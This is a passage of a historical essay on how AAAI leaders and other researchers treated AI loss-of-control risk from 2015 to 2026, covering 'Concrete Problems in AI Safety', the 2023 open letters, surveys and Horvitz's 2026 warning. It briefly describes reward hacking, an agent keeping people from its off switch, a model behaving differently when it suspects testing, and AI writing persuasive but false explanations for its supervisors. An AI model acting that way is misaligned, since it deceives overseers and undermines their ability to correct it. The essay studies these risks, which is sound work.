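In his address, Dietterich did not mention superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or machines that resist correction. He did discuss large disasters, warning that a single flaw repeated across a force of battlefield robots could be devastating, and he favoured a treaty banning autonomous weapons. The address is one of an AAAI president's best chances to set the field's agenda, and Dietterich's agenda had no explicit long-term part.

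Some of his reasoning also applies to the long-term worry. He observed that the best solution to an optimisation problem often lies at the edge of what the constraints allow, "precisely where the model is most likely to be incorrect". Examples range in scale from a car that does exactly 70 mph in fog, because its designer forbade only higher speeds, to Bostrom's paperclip machine.

The plan for Dietterich's FLI grant went further, since his systems would first rule out unsafe outcomes and only then maximise utility. If its designers had classed keeping people away from its off switch as unsafe, such a system would not do so for a slightly better chance of success. Anomaly detection doesn't help designers decide which outcomes to class as unsafe.

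He came closest to the subject in an interview with FLI about the grant, when he said that HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, had not gone rogue but "was just doing what it had been programmed to do". In the film, HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. His example illustrates Bostrom's argument fairly well, although in 2015 he had called fears of murderous self-aware machines closer to science fiction.

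### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In the summer of 2016, many researchers still wanted to keep long-term risks out of the discussion. Ariel Conn of FLI watched all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI and noticed that speakers were often "very adamant" that talks should stick to short-term issues (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*).

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, avoided the dispute by focusing on accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design. The researchers thought that discussing superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative, and that they could study the same faults in ordinary machine learning. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

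They set out five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- *Side effects*: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- *Reward hacking*: rewarded for seeing no mess, it shuts its eyes.
- *Scalable oversight*: people can't inspect every room, so it has to learn from occasional checks.
- *Safe exploration*: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
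- *Distributional shift*: it uses harsh factory cleaning products in an office.

The discussion of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows how hard these problems are. A designer could penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but there are too many things it could break to list them all. Penalising every change from the room's original state is worse, because the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything. A better rule compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can itself be dangerous, for instance if the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

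These problems overlap only partly with the October essay's five risks.

| Risk in the October essay | Nearest match in *Concrete Problems* | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Programming errors | Distributional shift | Close for learned systems in unforeseen situations, but ordinary bugs get little attention |
| Cyberattacks | None of the five | Security and abuse appear in a list of related problems |
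| Sorcerer's Apprentice | Side effects and reward hacking | Close, though the mistake is in a formal objective rather than a spoken order |
| Shared autonomy | Scalable oversight | Partial: it concerns people's limited time to check, not handovers of control |
| Jobs and wages | None of the five | Economic effects appear in the same list of related problems |

Safe exploration has no clear counterpart in the essay.

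Amodei and colleagues do not cite the essay or thank Dietterich or Horvitz. They cite Bostrom's book, FLI's open letter and the priorities document that came with it. They also credit informal writing by two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, as inspiration for parts of the paper. Steinhardt's piece dates from June 2015, four months before the essay. The similarities between the essay and the paper more likely come from a debate both groups were drawing on than from the essay's influence. There is stronger evidence that the 2015 grants influenced the paper, because one of them supported Christiano.

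The paper presented near-term problems, but Amodei and colleagues expected them to matter more as systems became more capable. They called the question of whether an agent will let people shut it down "an interesting problem in its own right". They also suggested leaving deliberate weaknesses as tripwires to catch a cheating system, but warned that a capable enough agent might recognise them. The paper is a much better example of absorption than Dietterich's address, because a student could work on its problems without taking any view on superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which tested three of the five problems against real cases, describes the original list as "commonly cited".

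### The Study's first report

Horvitz's century-long study, AI100, published its first report in September 2016. He sat on the committee that commissioned it but not on the seventeen-member panel that wrote it. The committee had limited the report to life in a typical North American city up to 2030, which left out military uses.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". That was a defensible forecast for the next fourteen years. But the report went well beyond its subject when it said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible", because a study of North American cities cannot establish what is possible. The 2008–2009 panel had agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, and five of its members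 also served on the 2016 panel, including Peter Stone, who chaired the 2016 panel.

In its summary and overview, the panel dismissed the danger as films portray it but did not address how people might lose control of AI, a question Horvitz had raised in his 2014 memo. It also warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI's development or drive it underground, which would hinder work on safety.

The panel was confident because, it wrote, each application of AI needed "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". That was a fair description in 2016, but the general-purpose models of 2026 have made it outdated. The committee expected mistakes and hoped future readers would find the report useful for "both its failures and successes" in prediction.

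### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI. Horvitz, whom DeepMind (2016) pictured among the founders, and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman were its first co-chairs. The Partnership's stated purpose was to "study and formulate best practices on AI technologies", improve public understanding and provide a place for discussion (Conn, 2016, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*).

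In 2015 Horvitz told the BBC that people would be careful with AI, but he did not explain why competing companies would be. The Partnership was a partial answer. He told Xconomy, for *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, that it would be a "fiercely independent" nonprofit whose board would include people from outside business. But the companies were paying for it, and best practices are only advice, which a company could ignore if it thought a rival was about to overtake it.

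At the launch of the Partnership on AI, Horvitz listed its topics as "ethics, privacy, transparency, bias, inclusiveness, and safety", according to M+E Connections. Safety could cover loss of control, but neither Horvitz nor the statement of purpose mentioned that risk. In *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024), he presented the Partnership as part of the same effort as the AAAI panel and AI100, this time with civil society taking part. The Partnership was still active in 2026.

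### Horvitz before the Senate and in *Science*

Two months after the launch, on 30 November, Horvitz testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, thought this was the first congressional hearing on AI (CRA, 2016, *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*). Horvitz spoke for Microsoft, not the Partnership. He devoted much of his written statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), to the benefits of AI, such as software that could catch fatal errors in hospitals.

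He did include a section on safety, in which he cited the October essay and *Concrete Problems* in consecutive footnotes. He covered attacks, unforeseen situations and shared control at some length. He gave one sentence to the long-term worry that "smart systems might be able to make modifications" to their own workings. He didn't say whether he shared this worry, only that it and the other concerns "frame directions for R&D".

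None of his six recommendations dealt specifically with safety. He asked for public funding for AI research in general and for research on its social consequences, as well as access to government data, ethical guidelines, privacy protection and worker training. He did not tell senators in his written statement whether to fund work on loss of control.

Horvitz discussed superintelligence and loss of control more openly in a July 2017 editorial for the journal *Science*, though he remarked that such fears echoed very old stories. He gave more space to nearer problems such as biased data, surveillance and lost jobs. On the longer term, he wanted people who disagreed about superintelligence to talk with one another and with experts in software verification, security and failsafe design. He did not repeat his prediction to the BBC that people would keep control.

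The differences in what he said probably reflect his changing audience more than a change in his views. Since 2008, he had treated loss of control as a suitable subject for research. He said so most clearly when writing for scientists and said the least about it to the senators, who could have funded that research.

### A conference on AI, ethics and society

In February 2018, AAAI itself joined the Association for Computing Machinery, whose magazine had published the October essay, to hold the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. AAAI's 2015 meeting had included a workshop on such questions. The new conference took place in New Orleans alongside AAAI's annual conference and published its own proceedings. Rossi was one of its chairs.

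Dietterich's term as president had ended in 2016, so he deserves at most part of the credit for the conference. Lawyers, philosophers and economists could now publish on AI alongside computer scientists, at a meeting backed by the field's main society. He and Horvitz could not have achieved this by writing an essay in their own names.

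## What AAAI's leaders have said since 2023

In August 2022 Horvitz was studying an early version of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released. He recalled in 2024 that what he saw persuaded him to ask for permission to show the model to experts in many other fields. In March 2023 he and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. In 2015 he and Dietterich had seen "surprisingly little progress" toward AGI, which was one of their main reasons for thinking the danger was distant.

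### Two open letters in the spring of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, went much further than FLI's 2015 letter, which had asked only for research. The 2023 signatories wanted every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and complained that companies were racing to build minds that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They cited the "Sparks" paper as evidence that AI was catching up with people at general tasks.

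Horvitz had therefore helped supply the evidence for a letter he does not seem to have signed. By that May, the letter had more than 27,000 signatures. FLI's list of the most prominent signatories from that month does not include Horvitz, Dietterich or Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president. Selman is third on the list, as a "past president of AAAI".

Nineteen past, serving and incoming presidents of the society, including Dietterich, Horvitz, Rossi and Selman, replied in early April with a letter of their own. Apparently every living president signed it. The letter, which is on AAAI's website, offers "a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field". The presidents were concerned that AI systems could make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, give bad actors new tools and affect jobs.

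| | FLI's letter, March 2023 | The presidents' letter, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should | Pause the largest training runs and agree on safety rules that outside experts audit | Give university researchers access to their models and share information about safety and fairness |
| Governments should | Impose a moratorium if companies won't pause, set up regulators and track large pools of computing power | Fund research on large models, regulate applications and stop criminal uses |
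| Researchers should | Make existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust | Expand their work on safety, ethics and AI's effects on society |
| Loss of control | Named as a risk | Not mentioned |

The presidents did not mention extinction or superintelligence either. They came closest when they encouraged study of "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI". Dietterich and Horvitz had conceded more in October 2015, when AI was much weaker, by telling computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control.

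The number of signatories may explain some of this. If each of the nineteen independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a sentence about loss of control, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 per cent. A letter that needs everyone's agreement will tend to leave out whatever a few people dislike, so it's poor evidence of what any one signatory believed.

The presidents' request that governments "insightfully regulate applications" also may not cover a model that does damage before anyone has turned it into a product, as the research models that compromised other organisations' systems did in 2026. Rules for applications cover products such as a hospital diagnostic tool or a program that screens job applicants.

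Selman signed both letters without contradicting himself. The presidents did not argue against a pause, and most of their recommendations would have made sense during one.

### The statement on extinction

Seven weeks later Horvitz signed a much starker statement. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the single sentence of 22 words on 30 May, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

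Horvitz and Selman both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In 2009, as chairs of the AAAI panel, they had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. At least three more of the panel's twenty-five members also signed: Sheila McIlraith, Michael Wellman and David McAllester, who had led the subgroup on control. Dietterich and Rossi are not among the first 250 or so names on the page as it stood the day after publication.

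A missing name is weak evidence of disagreement. The list doesn't show who was asked, and people decline to sign statements for many reasons, including dislike of the wording.

Horvitz's signature is better evidence, though he risked little by signing. The statement did not commit anyone to a particular measure, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer. Supporting a pause would have been far more awkward for him, because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. He may also have thought a pause was unworkable.

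The statement is compatible with the first half of his 2015 estimate, "very small and far in the future". Nuclear war is unlikely in any given year but is still a global priority because it would do so much harm. The second half is harder to reconcile with the statement, since governments rarely give a danger the same priority as pandemics if they expect it to remain distant for generations. The 2015 ranking is harder still to reconcile with it, because Dietterich and Horvitz introduced the nearer problems with "more importantly", while the statement puts extinction on a level with the worst dangers people already face.

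### Ten priorities for both horizons

A year later Horvitz dropped that ranking in print. Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) made ten recommendations in *Now, Later, and Lasting*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine that had carried the 2015 essay. They wrote as the founder and leaders of AI100, the century-long study at Stanford. Vincent Conitzer chaired its standing committee, McIlraith was about to succeed him, and Peter Stone had chaired it earlier. The right-hand column below gives the nearest match from the 2015 essay, either one of its five risks or its concession about loss of control.

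| Priority in 2024 | What it involves | Nearest concern in the 2015 essay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific foundations | Finding out why AI systems behave as they do, and why some abilities appear suddenly as models grow | None |
| 2. Safety, reliability, equity | More research on unsafe, unfair and inaccurate models, and more openness from the companies that build the largest ones | Programming errors |
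| 3. Regulation | Audits and laws that encourage developers to report new abilities and deal with them | None |
| 4. Disinformation | Ways to trace where content came from, and laws against deception and impersonation | None |
| 5. Resources | Access for universities to computing power, data and models | None |
| 6. Vibrancy of the academy | Incentives for leading researchers to stay at universities | None |
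| 7. Jobs and economy | Tracking AI's effects on work, and new ways for people and AI to work together | Jobs and wages; shared autonomy |
| 8. Diplomacy | International norms, negotiated with authoritarian governments too | None |
| 9. Deep currents | Study of slow effects on identity, agency and dependence on AI companions | None |
| 10. Catastrophic outcomes | Investigating and preventing the worst outcomes, including loss of control | Loss of control |

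Horvitz and colleagues noted a "growing divide in the field" between people who focus on short-term effects and those who focus on long-term ones. They thought both were "of critical importance" and did not sort their ten items into short-term and long-term groups. Only the last two items are clearly about the long term, and even the tenth includes using AI to design fast-spreading pathogens, which could be a near-term danger. Nothing in the text suggests that the items are ranked, although catastrophe comes last.

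In their 2015 essay, Dietterich and Horvitz wanted researchers to study loss of control and to develop safety practices if they found a significant risk. In the tenth priority, from 2024, Horvitz and his co-authors wanted failsafe designs and safeguards to be part of the investigation, without waiting for its result. They also asked for laws to "preclude deployment of powerful AI systems" that fall short of standards of due diligence, which is closer to FLI's letter than to anything Horvitz told the Senate in 2016.

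It was also a considerable change of position for Stone. He had chaired the AI100 panel that in 2016 thought a race of superhuman robots was probably impossible, and he now put his name to a warning about "irrevocable losses of human control".

The paper's weakness is that a government can't use its list of ten priorities to decide what to fund next. Horvitz and colleagues admitted that the recommendations were "high-level and broad". The 2015 essay was more useful in this respect because its ranking was clear, even to a funder who disagreed with it.

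Horvitz also kept adjusting his emphasis to his audience. In his June 2024 essay for a book on AI and science, he listed "recognized risks" to the media, biosecurity, fairness, safety, privacy and security, but did not mention loss of control. He wrote that he was "cautious and concerned" about how people might harness AI.

### AAAI's panel of 2025 and its survey

AAAI's next collective assessment was more sceptical about AGI. It came from a new presidential panel led by Rossi, and AAAI published it in March 2025, at the end of her term. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel brought together 24 experienced researchers and examined 17 topics. Its members included Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and Russell.

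The 2008–2009 panel had reported only its members' opinions. This time the organisers also surveyed the wider field and received 475 responses. AAAI (2025) reports that about 20 per cent of respondents were students, 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

Of those who answered the question, 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About 70 per cent opposed the proposal that research aimed at AGI stop until people could fully control such systems. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, some opposed a halt because they thought nobody could enforce it, and a smaller but notable group supported one.

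The 475 respondents chose to take part, so the 76 per cent figure may be off by more than the roughly four percentage points expected of a random sample that size. Only about 90 of them were corporate researchers, and those came from all kinds of companies. Few of the respondents can have worked on the most advanced systems, which a handful of companies were building in private.

The answers also do not show when respondents expect AGI or how seriously they take the risk of losing control of it. Someone can doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still expect it within ten years by another method. Opposition to a halt is hard to interpret because "fully control" is a demanding condition that engineers do not meet for cars or power stations either. A respondent could consider loss of control a serious risk and still oppose stopping all research until that risk was zero.

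The panel itself, according to The Decoder's summary, found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning and causal reasoning, could not learn continuously and lacked a human-like memory for particular events. The 2009 panel had argued in the same way, treating the shortcomings of existing systems as a reason to think that general intelligence was some way off. The point about planning soon became dated, because fourteen months later the leading models were becoming too capable for METR's tests of long tasks.

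In December 2025, members of the report team began a series of recorded discussions and chose AGI as the topic of the first one, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

### Dietterich's later views

There is much less evidence about Dietterich than about Horvitz. Dietterich signed the presidents' letter of 2023 and is named on the panel report of 2025, but both are joint documents, and neither shows how likely he now thinks loss of control is.

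His best-known statement on the new systems is a 2023 lecture, "What's Wrong with Large Language Models and What We Should Be Building Instead". He complained that such models are expensive to train and update, make false and self-contradictory statements, and sometimes produce socially or ethically inappropriate output. He proposed splitting them into separate components for language, factual knowledge and other jobs such as planning. Engineers could then correct a fact without retraining the whole system.

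Dietterich's view in the lecture is recognisably the one he held in 2015, which Oregon State University's press release called "a little more pedestrian than most". He applies his old concern about unreliable algorithms to a new kind of machine, and again proposes good engineering as the remedy.

A modular design could also help with loss of control, since people can inspect and replace a separate planning component more easily than one spread through a neural network's billions of numbers. But the component would have to be simple enough to inspect, and if engineers built it as another large neural network, it would have the same problem.

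Horvitz's public position has changed a great deal since 2015, and there is no comparable sign of change from Dietterich. But Dietterich may have changed his mind without saying so prominently, so it would be wrong to infer from the lecture that he still considers the risk "very small and far in the future".

### A narrowing window

Horvitz made his most urgent statement in "A narrowing window to understand AI", an editorial published in the journal *Science* on 4 June 2026. He and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss technical university EPFL, warned that the window for AI that people can understand and guide "may close beyond recovery". Editorials in *Science* express their signers' own views (Science, 2026), so this was not a statement by Microsoft or AAAI.

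Horvitz had been working towards this concern for some time. In his 2024 essay he contrasted neural networks with the AI of his youth, which he had helped to build on probability and utility. One such program was Pathfinder, which helped doctors to diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. Suppose a program of this kind starts with a 10 per cent probability that a patient has a certain disease. It then learns of a feature that appears in 80 per cent of patients with the disease and 20 per cent of the others. The new probability is

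(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

If that answer is wrong, an engineer can check three numbers, each of which means something. A large neural network has billions of numbers, and hardly any of them means anything by itself, so researchers have to study it by experiment. Horvitz compared this to the study of nervous systems.

TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* summarises three trends that, according to the editorial, make this ignorance more dangerous: AI systems are designing and refining other AI systems, people's understanding of AI is shrinking, and AI's understanding of people is growing.

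The first trend removes people from the design process, which used to teach them how the systems worked. An engineer who approves a training method designed by a machine may learn nothing about the result. TechRadar says the systems do this "independently", which is too strong given how two leading models performed in Epoch AI's test that October. A person is still in charge of most AI research in 2026, but often reads little of the code.

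The second trend is that the share of a system researchers understand can shrink, even though they know more about neural networks every year. In this invented example, systems double in complexity each year while people's knowledge of them grows by 50%.

| | Complexity of the system | Amount people understand | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| After 1 year | 200 | 60 | 30% |
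| After 3 years | 800 | 135 | 17% |
| After 5 years | 3,200 | 304 | 9.5% |

In the example, knowledge grows more than sevenfold in five years, yet people end up much further from understanding the system than when they started. Nobody has measured how fast either knowledge or complexity is growing. The example also assumes that knowledge should be compared with complexity, but a few general principles might explain much of a very complicated system.

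The third trend is that the systems can model their users' fear, uncertainty and need to belong. A program that predicts its user well can be a better tutor or doctor's assistant, but it can also write the explanation its supervisor is most likely to accept, whether or not it is true. The self-driving car raises the same problem, because it can predict its passenger's answer and so has no reason to ask.

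People safely rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still do not fully agree on how they work, but careful trials were enough. Careful testing may be enough for AI too, but an AI system, unlike an anaesthetic, may act differently in a test than in ordinary use if it suspects that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes does.

AI might also widen the window again, since a machine that can design a neural network may be able to explain one. This is probably the most hopeful reply to Horvitz and West, but it requires a way to check the explanations, and the third trend makes persuasive but false ones more likely.

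### From "far in the future" to "beyond recovery"

The two views are logically compatible. "Very small and far in the future" is an estimate of how likely loss of control is and when it might come, whereas Horvitz and West are warning about understanding when they write "may close beyond recovery", and "may" doesn't commit them to any probability.

In practice they are hard to combine. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) quotes Horvitz and West's warning that people might come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". If people depend on a system they cannot guide, they can no longer correct it, which is close to what loss of control means. The danger is also not far in the future, because the window is already narrowing.

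The wording resembles FLI's 2023 complaint about minds that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". FLI's signatories thought this had already happened, whereas Horvitz and West thought people could still prevent it with "sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible". In December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that AI "is slipping beyond our control" (ABC News, *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'*, 2026).

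The reasons for Horvitz's worry have changed, as has its urgency. In 2015 he and Dietterich were mostly responding to the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion, which they argued was unlikely because of the limits of computation. In the 2026 warning, people could lose control gradually, without an explosion or even a superintelligence, by relying on systems that each seemed useful when they adopted them. Horvitz had mentioned a "slow, insidious course of refinement" in 2014, but he was describing other people's scenarios. AI that designs AI, which was a concession in the October essay, is now one of his three main reasons for concern. If people can't undo the loss of control, the October essay's advice to adopt safeguards once study had shown a significant risk looks too slow.

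Like the 2014 warnings that Horvitz once answered, the editorial is an argument, not an experimental report. Its readers have much more relevant evidence to compare it with than Hawking's readers had. Press coverage has also reversed direction. Horvitz promised that AI would not kill us in the BBC's 2015 headline, but TechRadar's 2026 headline was about his warning that people must understand it "before it's, well, too late".

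Horvitz's remedy has hardly changed since LookOut and the 2008–2009 panel. In 2024 he and his co-authors wanted new forms of work that support "the primacy of human agency", and in 2026 he was still asking researchers to keep AI understandable enough for people to guide.

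## Absorbed or deflected: the arguments and the evidence since 2015

If Dietterich and Horvitz absorbed the long-term worry in their reply, the near-term research they asked for should since have supplied methods, money and people for work on controlling far more capable systems, and that work should have appeared in ordinary journals and conferences. If they deflected the worry, the subject should have stayed on web forums and at a few nonprofits while mainstream researchers fixed the systems they already had. But AI improved so much after 2015 that the outcome alone can't show who caused it.

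### The dispute on LessWrong

Both readings appeared on LessWrong, a web forum whose members had been discussing superintelligence for years, within days of the January post. Dietterich and Horvitz had called the trouble with literal instructions "not a new problem", and their remedies were a machine that knows what people find reasonable and one that notices its own misunderstandings. The person who started the thread, now headed *(misleading title removed)*, called both remedies "hopelessly beyond the current state of the art" and complained that the two men never engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control "qualitatively harder". The poster suspected that they pictured an endless series of slightly better Siris and that their real, unstated objection was that superintelligence would never happen, and wondered how anyone could change their minds.

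The first complaint is weak, because a remedy that nobody can build yet is a reason for the research the two men wanted. The second is much stronger. It also applies to their October article, which still did not discuss whether a machine that can predict people's answers would still ask them what to do. The suspicion about their private views was probably wrong, at least about Dietterich, who wrote that year that nobody could rule out an intelligence explosion.

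The first reader to reply found the quoted excerpt misleading, partly because it broke off mid-paragraph, and said it didn't fit what he knew of Dietterich and Horvitz. Another reader called him "jsteinhardt", so he was almost certainly Jacob Steinhardt, who helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the following year. The second reader pointed out that both men were near the top of the open letter's list of signatories. On this interpretation, they were telling the public to stay calm and fund more safety research.

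The poster answered that the field did not have the problem under control and that "no-one in mainstream AI academia" was working on it for superintelligence. A defender challenged the poster to find the phrase in the post that matched an open problem Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had just presented at an AAAI workshop. The phrase was probably "always be open for feedback", since the institute's paper that week was on corrigibility. The defender also thought it more effective "to treat AI safety issues as mainstream than fringe", and feared that involving Congress or the press without experts would do more harm than good.

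The poster's claim about academia was a slight exaggeration. The corrigibility paper came from a nonprofit, and workshops are easier to get into than the main conference. The defender's claim that the institute was "rapidly becoming mainstream" was really a forecast. The institute did not become mainstream, and it later cut back its technical research in favour of campaigning, but its idea of a system that accepts correction gained much wider acceptance.

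A reader argued that superintelligence is dangerous mainly if it arrives fast, and another replied that Dietterich and Horvitz hadn't explicitly argued that it would arrive slowly. They seem to have answered this objection in their October essay, where they argued for a slow arrival on grounds of computational complexity.

### Russell's list of dismissals

Stuart Russell, who had signed the same open letter, lost patience with his colleagues over the next few years. His 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* lists arguments he had heard for ignoring the risk. Some are barely arguments, such as the point that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. The table shows the more serious ones beside what Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in *Rise of Concerns About AI*.

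| Dismissal | Russell's answer | Did Dietterich and Horvitz use it in October 2015? |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is impossible | Nobody has given evidence for this, and betting against human ingenuity is a poor form of insurance | No. They doubted an explosion but allowed for "significant jumps" in ability |
| It is too far off to matter | When to start depends on how long the preparations take | Partly. They ranked it below nearer problems but wanted people to study it |
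| People can switch the machine off | A superintelligent machine would have thought of that | No |
| Machines won't want to survive unless people build that in | Survival helps with almost any objective | No |
| The people who worry don't understand AI | Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky all raised concerns | Only a hint, in the remark that they were "mostly from outside of computer science" |
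| Talk of risk ignores the benefits | Nuclear safety engineers are not against electricity | No, though they put the benefits first |
| A culture of safety will deal with it | That culture consists of people pointing out what could fail | No, but Horvitz's prediction to the BBC was close to it |

Russell illustrated the second row with an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because they couldn't know how long a defence would take. Dietterich and Horvitz left out this uncertainty when they ranked problems by likelihood and nearness. On the sixth row, Russell added that accidents destroy benefits too. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the earlier yearly rate.

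Russell criticized the first AI100 report most harshly. Its panel had written that "a race of superhuman robots" was probably not even possible. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected tribalism, an instinct to "circle the wagons" against attacks on AI. He had no evidence about the panel's motives, and a race of superhuman robots is a narrower and more far-fetched idea than superhuman AI. But he was right that the panel gave no argument for its claim.

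Most of the list therefore doesn't apply to Dietterich and Horvitz. Their view of the engineering problem was even close to Russell's. He blamed what he called the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified, because people can't specify it completely. That is the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, and Dietterich and Horvitz had also wanted machines to reason about what people intend. But they presented it as one of four technical risks that current research was already addressing, while Russell thought it meant rebuilding the foundations of the field. He also complained that sceptics had "failed to explain" why superintelligent systems would stay under human control. Dietterich and Horvitz hadn't explained it either, though they had argued that such systems were unlikely to arrive suddenly.

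### A firmer dismissal in the same magazine

*Communications of the ACM* carried a much less accommodating article sixteen months after it published the October essay. In *AI Dangers* (2017), computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and computational linguist Shalom Lappin, both at universities in Gothenburg, argued that most of the case for existential risk rests on "mere logical possibility".

They first addressed the claim that computing power doubles at a steady rate and that intelligence will follow. They replied that faster chips are not the same as smarter programs, and that AI had advanced in irregular spurts. Nearly all the recent successes had come from supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, but most of the world's data is unlabeled. The successes were also in narrow tasks, and none of the programs improved itself in the loop that Good had imagined. They conceded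 that Bostrom's paperclip argument was "more subtle" but thought he had paid too little attention to existing technology.

This was a fair description of AI in 2017, but it quickly became outdated as a forecast because language models soon began learning from enormous amounts of unlabelled text. By 2026, AI was speeding up AI research in at least one leading company.

Their reasoning about probability was inconsistent, even without hindsight. They called the chance of a singularity "exceedingly small", at least for the foreseeable future. A few sentences later they wrote that AI, unlike climate change or gene editing, was too immature for anyone to assess the risk credibly. But nobody can know that a risk is exceedingly small without being able to assess it. AAAI's 2009 panel had the same problem.

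Dubhashi and Lappin went further than Dietterich and Horvitz. They did not ask anyone to study loss of control, and they contrasted superintelligence with a "very real and substantive threat", the loss of jobs. They cited reports that automation could eliminate up to half the jobs in some Western economies within a few decades.

They also praised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for grounding concerns in real machine learning. Because the paper set aside the dispute over superintelligence, readers could easily welcome it as a substitute for the long-term worry. Some could see it as a way to bring that worry into machine learning research, while others could use it to turn attention away from the worry.

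### What AAAI's fellows were asked

By then both sides were counting the experts who agreed with them. In 2015 Slate Star Codex had published a list of eminent researchers who took AI risk seriously, in response to the writer Ramez Naam's list of doubters. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI ran a survey instead.

In March 2016 AAAI sent a survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it had a single question. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, replied.

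| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline denying that experts considered superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows together and wrote that, for 92.5 per cent of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

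Russell had been one of the fellows who answered "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it threatened humanity, and that Bostrom's argument did not depend on the date being close. Etzioni could have added the middle rows instead and written that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

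Dafoe and Russell's reply to the headline is convincing, but they were less careful with their own numbers. "Inevitable" is too strong a word for the views of people who were asked only when it would happen. Dafoe and Russell also cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom of the hundred most cited researchers in AI, in which more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Walsh (2017) noted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the hundred had replied. If Dafoe and Russell meant that group, "more than half" could be as few as fifteen people.

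Etzioni replied in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should discuss the risk on the basis of data. His considered view was milder than his headline. *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) quotes him as calling malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. As evidence that it wasn't urgent, he cited a contest his institute had run on the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam. Some 8,000 teams competed, and no program scored above 60 per cent.

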